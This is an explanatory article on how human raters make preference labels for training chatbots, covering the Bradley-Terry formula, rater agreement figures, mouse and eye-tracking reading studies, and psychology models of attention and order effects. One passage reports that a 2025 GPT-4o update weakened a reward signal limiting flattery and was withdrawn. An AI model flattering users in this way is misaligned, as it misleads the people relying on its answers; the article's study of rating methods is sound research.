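# Which parts of a response drive human raters' preference labels

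## How a preference label is made, and what it means for a passage to drive it

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, called the rater, chose. The rater may be a paid worker or a volunteer. Companies that build chatbots collect these labels in bulk because most people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good. The companies use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

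A preference label is a single choice, even when the response runs to several paragraphs. The rater may have based that choice on the whole text or on a few conspicuous passages, such as a confident first line or a glaring mistake. It is hard to tell which, partly because the label records so little.

### One label from start to finish

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gathered its early labels. A worker typed a message asking for help with some task, then saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued, typically producing about four comparisons in total. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful, but mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. They expected little fact-checking,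 and workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

The interface also let workers mark how strongly they preferred one response. The team dropped the comparisons with the weakest mark and ignored the strength of the rest, so narrow and overwhelming preferences entered the training data with the same label.

OpenAI's procedure for summaries was much more tightly controlled. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare pairs of very short summaries of Reddit posts. They gave raters a written list of what to look for, roughly in order of weight, starting with whether the summary kept the essence of the post, and told them there were no firm rules for trading one quality off against another. Before seeing the post or comparing the summaries, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which more or less forced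 them to read it in full. They then marked their confidence on a nine-point scale. Most pairs went to only one rater.

The label now goes into training. The developers show the reward model the prompt with each response in turn, and adjust it so that the chosen response tends to get the higher score. What links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

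P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If r_A = 1.3 and r_B = 0.5, the predicted share of raters who would choose A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on their difference. Bai and colleagues compared such predictions with workers' actual choices, and the two matched very well for reward models trained only on helpfulness labels.

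Each score applies to a whole response. Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model scores only entire summaries, and the data behind such models are just as coarse. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page describes 128,287 human votes on pairs of responses, each stored as a loss, a tie or a win. Responses in one large collection of this kind averaged 269 tokens (words or pieces of words) in early 2024, so a vote reduces about 540 tokens of text to one of a few outcomes. The label does not record where in that text the rater made up their mind, though statistics over many pairs can show which features tend to go with winning.

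### Where human labels are used in 2026

Anthropic still uses paid annotation. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, it wrote that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also wrote that the later stages of training aim to produce behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, a written statement of values, so human choices are now used alongside a written standard.

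Volunteers vote on Arena, a public website originally called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one answer or for neither. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. By early September 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 alone had 72,099 votes, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings from the Chinese outlet IT之家. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model only to votes that visitors cast before they learn the models' names, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

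Arena scores models rather than single responses, and it uses the Elo scale from chess, on which about 174 points equal one unit in the formula above. In IT之家's digest of 23 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. With a 24-point lead, Gemini would be expected to win about 53% of its contests with Claude, leaving aside ties and Arena's adjustment for style. The same gap could arise because most of those contests are close, in which case a small conspicuous difference could tip many of them, or because voters have strong preferences that cancel out across prompts.

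Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products give a related signal, a rating of one response instead of a choice between two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added this signal to the training of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it withdrew the update within days. According to the same account, OpenAI's reward signals are meant to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written Model Spec, and whether users like them.

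The other alternatives to a human choice are AI judges and rubrics. An AI judge is a language model that compares the two responses in the rater's place. When Chiang and colleagues used GPT-4 this way, it agreed with experts 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as ordinary voters did. A rubric breaks the verdict into written criteria. Stiennon and colleagues supplemented their comparisons with one, asking human raters for separate scores from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A low accuracy score narrows down what went wrong but does not show which sentence was at fault.

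### How often raters agree

Two raters sometimes give different labels to the same responses, so labels don't depend on the text alone. The table adds two more data sets to those above: the general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues, and the chat responses in *Safe RLHF* (2023), where crowdworkers gave one overall preference covering both helpfulness and safety. Two raters choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time.

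| Source | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters and researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with each other | 72–73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters with each other | 73% (77% in a separate group) |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers with each other | 62% |
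| Chiang and colleagues | Voters and experts | 73–83% |
| Chiang and colleagues | Experts with each other | 79–90% |

The 63% is how often Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers, though readers often take it for agreement between raters. Agreement depends heavily on which pairs people see. For summaries, it ran from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

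If two raters from the same pool judge independently and agree 73% of the time, that rate alone doesn't determine how accurately one could predict a single rater's label. Every pair of responses might be equally hard, with each rater giving the majority's answer with probability p. The raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 73% when p is about 0.84, and the best possible guess would match a single rater's label 84% of the time. Alternatively, all raters might agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. That also gives 73% agreement (0.46 + 0.27), but the best possible guess would match a single rater's label only 73% of the time. Mixtures of the two cases fall in between, so the accuracy of predictions made from part of a response should be compared with a maximum somewhere between 73% and 84%, rather than with 100%.

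Some of the disagreement is noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Some seems to come from differences in what people notice. Researchers who discussed a comparison ended up agreeing about 95% of the time, though people also tend to give way to one another in discussion. Chiang and colleagues had their experts check facts with search engines, which took three to five minutes a pair. They attributed most of the gap between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and an error that a voter overlooked cannot have counted against the response.

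Some disagreement also comes from the question raters are asked. When the crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose from 62% to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, presumably because they no longer had to decide how to weigh one against the other.

High agreement doesn't show what drove a label either, since two raters can agree because the same bold heading swayed them both. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt, that a rater may have no settled preference to report and may form one on the spot from whatever stands out. In a data set of harm ratings, leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Those were ratings on a scale, though, and the paper grants that choices between two concrete responses of clearly different quality probably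 do rest on stable preferences. The doubt applies most to pairs that are close in quality or involve value judgments.

### Four senses of "drive"

Saying that a passage "drove" a label can mean at least four things: the rater read the passage, the passage predicts the label, changing the passage would change the label, or the rater gives the passage as the reason. People easily confuse these meanings, and an invented example helps distinguish them.

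A user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge. Response A reads: "Great question! Hard-boiled eggs keep for one week. Leave the shells on, because peeled eggs dry out. Tip: write the date on the box." The word "Tip" is in bold. Response B reads: "Hard-boiled eggs keep for three weeks. Leave the shells on, because peeled eggs dry out." The rater chooses A.

- The rater went over the sentence about shells twice. It is the same in both responses, so for all that reading it could not favour either.
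- Across the whole data set, responses that open with "Great question!" win 70% of the time, because the model that writes this way also tends to give better answers. The opening predicts the label. Delete it here, and the rater still chooses A.
- The rater barely glanced at the tip, but it made A look more thorough. Delete it, and the rater chooses B.
- Asked for a reason, the rater writes that A has the right storage time. It does. But this rater did not know the right time beforehand, and with the two numbers swapped would have chosen A all the same and given the same reason.

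Each of the four passages drove the label in one sense but not in at least one other. The senses will seldom separate this clearly in real cases, since a passage that changes many raters' choices will usually predict labels too, and raters presumably have some insight into their own reasons. But each kind of evidence measures only one sense directly, and the others have to be inferred. Recordings of where raters look measure the first sense, analyses of votes measure the second, and raters' written explanations measure the fourth. Only experiments that change the text and collect new labels measure the third.

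### The claim under test

Only the third sense matters for whether a label reflects the whole response. The claim to test is that a label comes from a few spans, meaning that changing those spans would often flip the label but comparable changes elsewhere would not. A span is any continuous stretch of a response, from a few words to a paragraph.

Let p be the share of raters who choose A, and p_s the share who choose A after someone alters span s and nothing else. The causal effect of the span is p − p_s. The few-spans claim holds for a pair if a small part of the text has effects large enough to move p across one half, and the rest has effects near zero.

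Two edits are "comparable" if they make the same kind and size of change, such as deleting sentences of similar length, but not if one adds a factual error and the other swaps a synonym. "Often" needs a baseline because labels flip even when nobody has changed the text. At 73% agreement, giving the same pair to a second rater reverses the label 27% of the time, so an edit has to reverse it more often than that.

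Small changes can decide a choice between two otherwise identical responses. Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve summaries with minimal edits, and a separate group preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. This result doesn't answer the harder question of whether such an edit would also flip a choice between two quite different summaries, which is what the few-spans claim is about.

A rater can judge well even when a particular passage drives the label. If one of two medical answers gives a dose ten times too high, that number should decide the label. A label can also be superficial without any particular passage driving it. Suppose that in the egg example, any other sentence of the same length would have worked as well as the tip. Then A won because it was longer, and the storage time still played no part in the choice.

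## What raters read, skip and reread

A passage that a rater never read cannot have affected the label, so records of what raters read are useful for ruling passages out. They are much weaker evidence that a passage mattered.

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded people as they read chatbot responses and chose between them. All three found that people read unevenly, and two found that the later parts of a response get less attention. Their results seem to differ on whether people read the preferred or the rejected response more closely.

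### How the studies recorded reading

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred all the text on the screen, and raters uncovered it a little at a time by moving the mouse over it. The software logged when the cursor entered and left each character, and a word counted as read if the cursor rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. The data set, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness data of Bai and colleagues, with three raters per pair. The 300 raters, native English speakers from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, each judged ten pairs for $3. Psychologists had already shown that this method picks up much the same reading patterns as an eye tracker, but only on texts of a sentence or two. The responses in PreferRead averaged 130 to 142 words.

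In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 participants, all with at least a master's degree, as they read in a laboratory. The responses came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. For each of 360 prompts, the researchers chose the two responses that the volunteers had ranked furthest apart. Participants read and rated one response, then the other, before saying which they preferred. They could decline prompts they felt unqualified to judge.

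*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) has the set-up closest to ordinary use. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing site, picked topics they wanted to know more about and typed their own questions, which models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 answered. In about half of the tasks, workers saw two answers side by side and chose one. In the rest, they saw a single answer and compared it with the previous one. A program used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking, and the site logged gaze and mouse position about ten times a second. The data set is called IFLLM.

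| | PreferRead | OASST-ETC | IFLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 300 crowdworkers | 24 people in a laboratory | 59 crowdworkers |
| Material | 1,000 pairs | 360 pairs | 695 pairs, 641 single answers |
| Recording | Mouse over blurred text | Eye tracker | Webcam and mouse |
| Layout of pairs | Both on one screen | One after the other | Side by side |
| "Chosen" means | The reader's own choice | The volunteers' earlier ranking | The reader's own choice |

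### How much of a response people read

Raters in PreferRead rested the cursor on 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. People skip short and predictable words such as "the" in any text, so the raters didn't necessarily ignore the rest. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded no direct look at 51% of words, even though the responses in their study averaged only 58 words.

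De Langis and colleagues found that raters rarely skipped words near the start of a response and skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. On average, raters skipped about 22 words of the rejected response and 16 of the chosen one. (This count must use a stricter definition of skipping than the 55% figure does, since 45% of a typical response would be about 60 words.) The researchers conclude that raters often decide partway through, and recognise a poor response early enough to leave the rest unread.

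The interface may exaggerate this. Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than reading normally, and some participants in a pilot study complained about the slowness. The extra effort gives raters more reason to stop early. Blurring also makes it hard to glance ahead for a number or a heading.

Chang and colleagues found a similar preference for early text without blurring any of it, but the pattern depended on length. People reached the end of short answers quickly and went back to reread, whereas they moved slowly through long answers and spent more of their time on the early part. Long answers overflowed their text box, so having to scroll may partly explain why people neglected the later text.

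Where raters focused also depended on which side of the screen an answer was on. In medium-length answers, they focused on the opening words when the answer was on the right, and around the end of the first line and the start of the next few when it was on the left. They also got through the left-hand answer faster. This suggests that the wording of an opening isn't all that draws people to it. Developers can average this effect out over a large data set by randomising which side each response appears on, but any single label may still depend on it. In PreferRead, at least, raters showed no overall preference for responses on either side.

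These averages combine very different reading habits. Some workers in IFLLM read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and turned back, and some barely read the answer at all. The real spread is probably wider, because the researchers removed 24 of the 83 original workers after checking how much of the text each had looked at and how well they summarised the conversation. 27 people completed 80% of the tasks that remained in the study. Webcam tracking is also imprecise, so the broad shift towards early text is more reliable than any finding about particular words.

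In PreferRead, raters who agreed with each other had covered 58% of the words and raters who disagreed had covered 57%, a difference well within chance. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming need not harm label quality. However, agreement is a poor test of label quality, because two raters who both stop before the same late error will agree with each other.

Stopping early can be sensible, since a rater who sees in the first sentence that a response answers the wrong question has little reason to read the rest. It becomes a problem when the later text would have changed their mind. If a response opens with a wrong guess and corrects it in the last paragraph, a rater who stops after the guess never credits the correction. A rater is more likely to notice a mistake in the last paragraph of a response they like, because they are more likely to read that far. This gives early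 text an advantage even without primacy, the extra weight that early items can get in the judgement of someone who has read everything.

### Rereading and hesitation

De Langis and colleagues divided each trial into three sections: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. They counted a section as reread if the rater left it and later came back for at least a second. Raters reread at least one section in 54% of trials. They went back to the chosen response in 38%, the prompt in 26% and the rejected response in 25%. Among raters who reread anything, 74% finished on the response they chose, which the researchers interpret as a last check before submitting. If so, raters check that their favourite is good enough more often than they check that the other response is worse.

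Rereading was no more common when the two responses had similar meanings, as measured by a language model, even though such pairs may be harder to tell apart. Personal habit seems to have played some part, but few raters reread in all ten of their trials or in none.

Agreement in this data set was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The raters matched the original data's label 59% of the time, a little below the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported between themselves and their workers.

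Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other. Going back and forth between the two responses, which happened in 18% of trials, was more common among those who disagreed. Raters who disagreed also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. These differences are small, and they don't show that rereading or going back and forth affects label quality, since two responses of similar quality could cause both hesitation and disagreement.

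In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they chose between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. People switched between the images 0.38 times a second when they reported low confidence, compared with 0.31 when they were highly confident. The number of switches alone distinguished highly confident choices from the others with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common category. Tracking hesitation therefore provides information that the preference label leaves out, but it is little help in identifying which part of either image made the choice difficult.

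If a few conspicuous passages drove most labels, we might expect different raters to linger on the same words. De Langis and colleagues measured this overlap for pairs of raters by dividing the number of words both had dwelt on by the number either had dwelt on. The overlap averaged 0.16 for raters who agreed and 0.13 for raters who disagreed, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

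That is very little overlap. If two raters each dwelt on 50 words, a score of 0.16 would mean that they had about 14 in common. Two raters who each picked 28% of the words at random would get the same score. This counts somewhat against the idea that certain passages draw every rater's attention. However, the measure is strict, because lingering on neighbouring words of the same sentence doesn't count as overlap. A glaring error might also draw every rater's attention but take only a moment to read.

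Dwelling on a passage doesn't necessarily mean the rater approves of it either. In one published record, a rater compared two answers to a question about flavourings for beef patties. One suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other digressed to mayonnaise and its use as a weapon. The rater lingered on the weapon remark and then chose the response that contained it, but the record doesn't show whether the remark helped that response, hurt it or made no difference.

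### Why rejected text can take longer to read

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that people spent more time per word on rejected responses than on chosen ones, and looked at each word more often. The effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations for total reading time per word. This seems to conflict with PreferRead, where raters skipped more of the response they rejected, and with IFLLM, where people were more likely to prefer a response the further they had read into it.

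Much of the conflict comes from how "chosen" is defined. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the original data set's labels, which came from the volunteers' rankings. Their own eye-tracking participants agreed with those labels in only 58% of trials, so in about two trials out of five, the participant preferred the "rejected" response. The finding is therefore mainly about how people read text that other people had ranked low.

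The studies also measured different quantities, so both results can be true of the same reader. Suppose someone reads all 100 words of a good response in 30 seconds, then gives up on a bad response of the same length after 50 words and 20 seconds. They read more of the good response and spent longer on it, but they spent more time on each word they read of the bad one (0.4 seconds, compared with 0.3).

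The layout may also have contributed. Someone with both responses on screen can stop reading the worse one and return to the better one. Participants in OASST-ETC saw one response at a time and had to rate it before moving on, so they had less reason to stop reading a poor response and could not return to a good one while reading the other.

Rejected responses may also just be harder to read. Word length doesn't explain why people read them more slowly, because longer words take more time and the chosen responses had slightly longer words on average. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also ran the responses through a model that predicts reading times from text alone. It too predicted more time per word for the rejected responses, with a gap of 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for the human readers. The model had no information about anyone's preferences, so something in the wording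 probably slows people down. The result is shaky, though, because the predicted gap was no longer statistically significant in a smaller set of 107 pairs that three participants had each read.

The difference in labels seems the most important of these explanations, because it means the studies measured different things. Rerunning the eye-tracking analysis with the participants' own choices would show how much of the gap is related to preference.

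The same study compared human reading with language models' attention weights, which are numbers that set how much one word affects the processing of another. For each response, the researchers ranked the words by how long people looked at them and by their attention weights in a model, then correlated the two rankings. The rankings from BERT, an older type of model that processes text in both directions at once, matched the human rankings better than those from text-generating models such as Llama and Mistral.

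Training on human preferences didn't bring models closer to human reading. Plain Llama 3.1 generally matched people better than its instruction-following version did, and better than a reward model built on it. Three reward models correlated more strongly with human reading when they received the prompt along with the response, as the participants had. But a high correlation doesn't show that a reward model scores responses by the passages people look at. A word can receive a lot of attention inside a model without changing the final score much, just as the rater in the beef example could linger on a remark without holding it against the response.

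### How well reading predicts the choice

If raters' reading is related to their preferences, a record of that reading should help predict the label. Chang and colleagues tested this on their 695 pairs, whose labels were hard to predict from the text. The models that wrote the answers seldom make errors a newcomer to the topic would notice. When asked which answer was better, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the worker's choice 53% of the time. Reward models that the researchers trained on the text alone matched it 55% to 56% of the time.

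They then trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, on features of the gaze and mouse records, including how long the worker spent on each answer and how far they got through it. Accuracy rose to 64%. The most useful features were mostly measures of time. They mattered more than answer length, which is often the strongest clue for a reward model given only text.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers picked the 50 most informative features using all 695 pairs, including those they later tested the predictions on, so some of the test answers leaked into the choice of features. When they used every feature, accuracy was 60.7%. A gain of about five points over text alone is the safer estimate.

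Mouse features contributed more to accuracy than webcam gaze features. Accuracy fell from 64% to 63% without the gaze features and to 61% without the mouse features. Mouse data was especially informative for long answers, where people had to move the mouse to scroll. For short answers they could leave it anywhere, and the random forest relied more on gaze.

These results concern how well reading behavior predicts preferences. Chang and colleagues, who want to use such signals in training, explain their result by saying that people spend more time on a response they like. On that account, the preference comes before the extra reading. The records cover the whole period in which the worker read, compared and decided, so they don't show which reading shaped the choice and which came after it.

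When people chose between two images in the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the image they looked at last was enough to predict their choice 76% of the time. The image they looked at first did not help predict it. Without the last look, the other gaze features still predicted 68% of choices, so the preference was visible earlier too. But the differences in those features were small. People spent an average of 2.30 seconds on the image they chose and 2.13 seconds on the other.

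### Does looking cause choosing?

Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about how gaze and preference are related, mostly using experiments with faces and snacks. In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. People looked at both about equally at first, but in the last second or so before they answered, their gaze drifted towards the face they were about to choose. When the two faces were closely matched, people were looking at the chosen face up to 83% of the time by the end. The researchers named this the gaze cascade and explained it as a loop in which people look longer at what they like, and looking at it makes them like it more. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the same drift with AI-generated images, again starting about a second before the decision.

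The drift alone doesn't show that looking affects what people choose, because it also appeared, though more weakly, when people had to pick the rounder face or the less attractive one. People evidently tend to look at whatever they are about to pick, even when they pick it because they dislike it.

Shimojo and colleagues also controlled where people looked. Two faces that the participant had rated about equally appeared alternately on opposite sides of the screen. One was shown for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300, and the participant followed them with their eyes. After six rounds, people chose the face they had looked at longer 59% of the time. This advantage disappeared when both faces appeared in the centre of the screen, and also when people kept their eyes on the centre while the faces appeared at the sides. In these conditions one face was still visible for longer,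 but people didn't have to shift their gaze to see it. The effect was also not reliable after only two rounds, or when people judged roundness.

This is evidence for a causal effect, although each version of the experiment had only 10 to 15 participants. The effect was modest. When participants looked three times as long at one of two equally attractive faces, the chance that they chose it rose from 50% to 59%.

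Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, built a precise model of how gaze affects choice. They had 39 hungry students rate snacks on a scale from −10 to 10 and then choose between pairs of them while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The model, usually called the attentional drift-diffusion model, assumes that people accumulate evidence for one option over the other and give less weight to whichever option they aren't looking at.

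Let V be the balance of evidence, starting at 0. Each millisecond it changes by a small amount that depends on where the person is looking:

Looking left: V changes by d(r_left − θ·r_right) + noise

Looking right: V changes by −d(r_right − θ·r_left) + noise

r_left and r_right are the person's ratings of the two snacks, d sets how fast V changes, and θ is the weight given to the snack they aren't looking at. The person takes the left snack when V reaches +1 and the right one when it reaches −1. If θ is 1, where they look makes no difference, and if θ is 0, the unattended snack doesn't count at all. A θ of 0.3 fitted the students' choices best, although fits to individual students averaged 0.52 and varied a lot.

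Suppose the left snack is worth 6 and the right one 5, with θ = 0.3. If we leave out the speed and the noise, looking left pushes the balance towards the left snack by 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5, and looking right pushes it towards the right one by 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.2. If the person looks at each snack for half the time, the average drift is (4.5 − 3.2)/2 = 0.65, which favours the better snack. If they look at the worse one 60% of the time, the average is 0.4 × 4.5 − 0.6 × 3.2 = −0.12, which favours the worse snack.

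This reversal has a limited effect on choices because the noise is large. With the speed and noise that fitted the students' data, and the drift held constant at its average, the chance of choosing the better snack is 1/(1 + e^−drift). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the average drift in place of the difference between two scores. The person chooses the better snack 66% of the time if they look at both equally, and 47% of the time if they spend 60% of their looking time on the worse one. With no discount, the drift would be 1 wherever they looked, and they would choose the better snack 73% of the time. Looking can therefore sway a close choice, but a large difference in value is much harder to overturn. If the snacks were worth 6 and 1, no realistic division of attention would make the worse one the favourite.

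Krajbich and colleagues found some evidence against the opposite reading, that people look longer at what they already like. People were no more likely to look first at the snack they had rated higher, and the length of their later looks barely depended on how much they liked the snack in view. The researchers also tried a model, though only a simple version, in which the emerging preference lengthens looks but looks don't affect the choice. It could reproduce the link between looking time and choice only by predicting far more separate looks than people made. The researchers say their data cannot establish a causal effect of looking on choice.

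Later work gives more support to the opposite reading, that liking steers gaze. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, worked out where people should look if they want to choose well without wasting time. The best policy is to look at options that seem valuable but whose value is still uncertain. Someone following it would look more at a promising option because they already liked it. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* raises another possibility, that some of the looking happens after people decide and before they report the decision. That could explain part of the late drift in the gaze cascade, and why the last look predicts the choice so well.

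It is still unclear whether attention influences choice, although several experiments that manipulated attention found that people more often chose the option that got more of it. In *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*, Bhatnagar and Orquin (2020) combined 18 published and unpublished articles and described causality as an open question. They still called the evidence mixed and highly contended in the 2022 journal version. Influence most plausibly runs both ways, with looking having a fairly small effect on choosing that matters mainly when the options are close.

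None of these experiments used chatbot responses, so their results should be applied to text with care. A picture of a snack shows nearly everything at a glance, whereas a rater has to keep reading to find out what a response says, and more reading can turn up a mistake as easily as a strength. Krajbich and colleagues also left negative values out of their choice experiment. If the snack model were extended to include them, looking at a bad option could count against it. For example, if one option is worth −4 and the other 2, looking at the bad one shifts the balance by −4 − 0.3 × 2 = −4.6, away from that option. Extra attention to a harmful or badly wrong response might then speed up its rejection.

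The experiments also measured how much people looked at each option as a whole. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not examine whether people were looking at a flaw in an image or at a part that matched the prompt. Even if looking longer at a response makes raters more likely to choose it, the effect applies to the whole response, whichever passage held their attention. The remark about mayonnaise as a weapon could in principle have won votes by keeping people on that response, even if nobody thought it answered the question. To find out, someone would have to delete the remark and show the pair to new raters.

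## How early, late and extreme passages weigh in an overall judgement

A rater has to turn many impressions of a response into one choice. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1940s, though mostly with descriptions of strangers, painful medical procedures and short films. They have often found that people judge the same material differently when its parts are reordered. Intensity seems to matter too, because people remember an experience partly by its most extreme moment.

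A response that opens well and ends with a mistake would gain from primacy, the extra weight people give to early items, and lose from recency, the extra weight they give to late ones. Which effect is stronger depends on how people take in the material and when they have to judge it.

### Trait lists and first impressions

The best-known evidence for primacy comes from lists of single words. In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch describes reading lists of traits to groups of people and asking them to describe someone who had those traits. One group of 34 people heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another group of 24 heard the same words in reverse order. Most people in the first group pictured an able person with a few shortcomings. Most of those who heard "envious" first pictured someone whose serious difficulties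 held their abilities back.

Asch thought people formed an impression from the first words and interpreted the later words to fit it. "Impulsive" and "critical" tended to sound like good qualities after "intelligent" and like bad ones after "envious". But when 24 new people heard the list in both orders, 14 said their impression changed and 10 said it didn't. Some of those 10 said they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds, so people can apparently avoid primacy by delaying judgement.

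A surprise at the end produced less consistent results. Asch put "evasive" either before or after six mostly favourable traits, such as "skillful" and "practical". The list that ended with "evasive" still tended to leave the better impression. Some people who heard the word last ignored it or treated it as a minor detail, while others said it overturned everything they had thought so far. If a late error in a chatbot response divides raters in the same way, its average effect could be small even though it decides many individual labels.

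Asch also found that people have trouble revising an impression once they have completed it. He read 52 people the first three traits of the original list as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another, then told them that both lists described the same person. Of these 52 people, 32 found it difficult to form a single impression, compared with 9 of 24 who had heard all six traits together. A rater who reaches a verdict halfway through a response may have similar trouble when the second half contradicts it, although raters know from the start that both halves belong together.

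Norman Anderson, another psychologist, explained primacy differently in the 1960s. In his account, each trait keeps a fixed value and the overall impression J is a weighted average:

J = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the values of the traits, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and s₀ is the neutral impression people start with. Primacy arises because people pay less attention to later words, which lowers those words' weights. In 1963, Anderson and Hubert tested this by asking people to recall the words as well as judge the person, so they had to pay attention to the whole list. The advantage of the early words then disappeared.

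If Asch is right, a strong opening could change how a careful reader understands everything after it. If Anderson is right, primacy should be strongest in raters who skim and weak in those who read to the end. On Anderson's explanation, the raters in PreferRead, who skipped more words as a response went on, would give the opening extra weight mainly because they had read more of it.

Averaging also means that adding text can raise or lower the overall judgement, depending on how good the added text is. Suppose someone starts from a neutral 5, gives every item the same weight, and reads two excellent paragraphs worth 9 each. Their impression is (5 + 9 + 9)/3, or about 7.7. Two more paragraphs worth 9 would raise it to 8.2, because the neutral starting point would count for less. Two decent paragraphs worth 6 would instead lower it from 7.7 to 7.0, even though they are better than neutral.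 Anderson similarly found that adding more very favourable traits to a description made a person more likeable, whereas adding mildly favourable traits to very favourable ones made them slightly less likeable. If raters average in this way, an adequate closing paragraph can lose an excellent response some votes.

### A formula for when order matters

In 1992, the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model that predicts when primacy or recency will appear. Their belief-adjustment model treats a person's opinion as a number between 0 and 1 that moves with each new piece of evidence:

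S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

S_{k−1} is the opinion before the new item and S_k is the opinion after it. The person's assessment of the item itself is s(x_k), R is the reference point they compare it with, and w_k is the weight they give to the difference.

When people ask whether each item counts for or against something, R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 to 1. The weight then depends on the current opinion:

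Negative item: w_k = α · S_{k−1}

Positive item: w_k = β · (1 − S_{k−1})

The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to bad news and good news respectively. The higher the person's current opinion, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, which applies the model to financial decisions, calls this a contrast or surprise effect.

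Suppose a rater's initial opinion of a response is 0.5, and α and β are both 1. The response contains a very good paragraph, worth +0.6, and another with an error, worth −0.5.

- If the good paragraph comes first, the opinion rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. The error then lowers it to 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40.
- If the error comes first, the opinion falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The good paragraph then raises it to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70.

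The same two paragraphs leave the rater at 0.40 or 0.70, depending only on which came last. To see why, let g be the strength of the good item and b the strength of the bad one. The final opinions are

Good, then bad: [S₀ + βg(1 − S₀)] × (1 − αb)

Bad, then good: S₀(1 − αb) + βg[1 − S₀(1 − αb)]

Subtracting the first from the second leaves αβgb, which here is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The starting opinion S₀ cancels out. The recency effect therefore grows with the strength of both items, so it should be largest when a strong paragraph is next to a serious error.

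Order makes no difference when every item is favourable, because each item closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. With two items, the final distance is (1 − S₀)(1 − βg₁)(1 − βg₂) whichever comes first. Order also makes no difference when every item is unfavourable.

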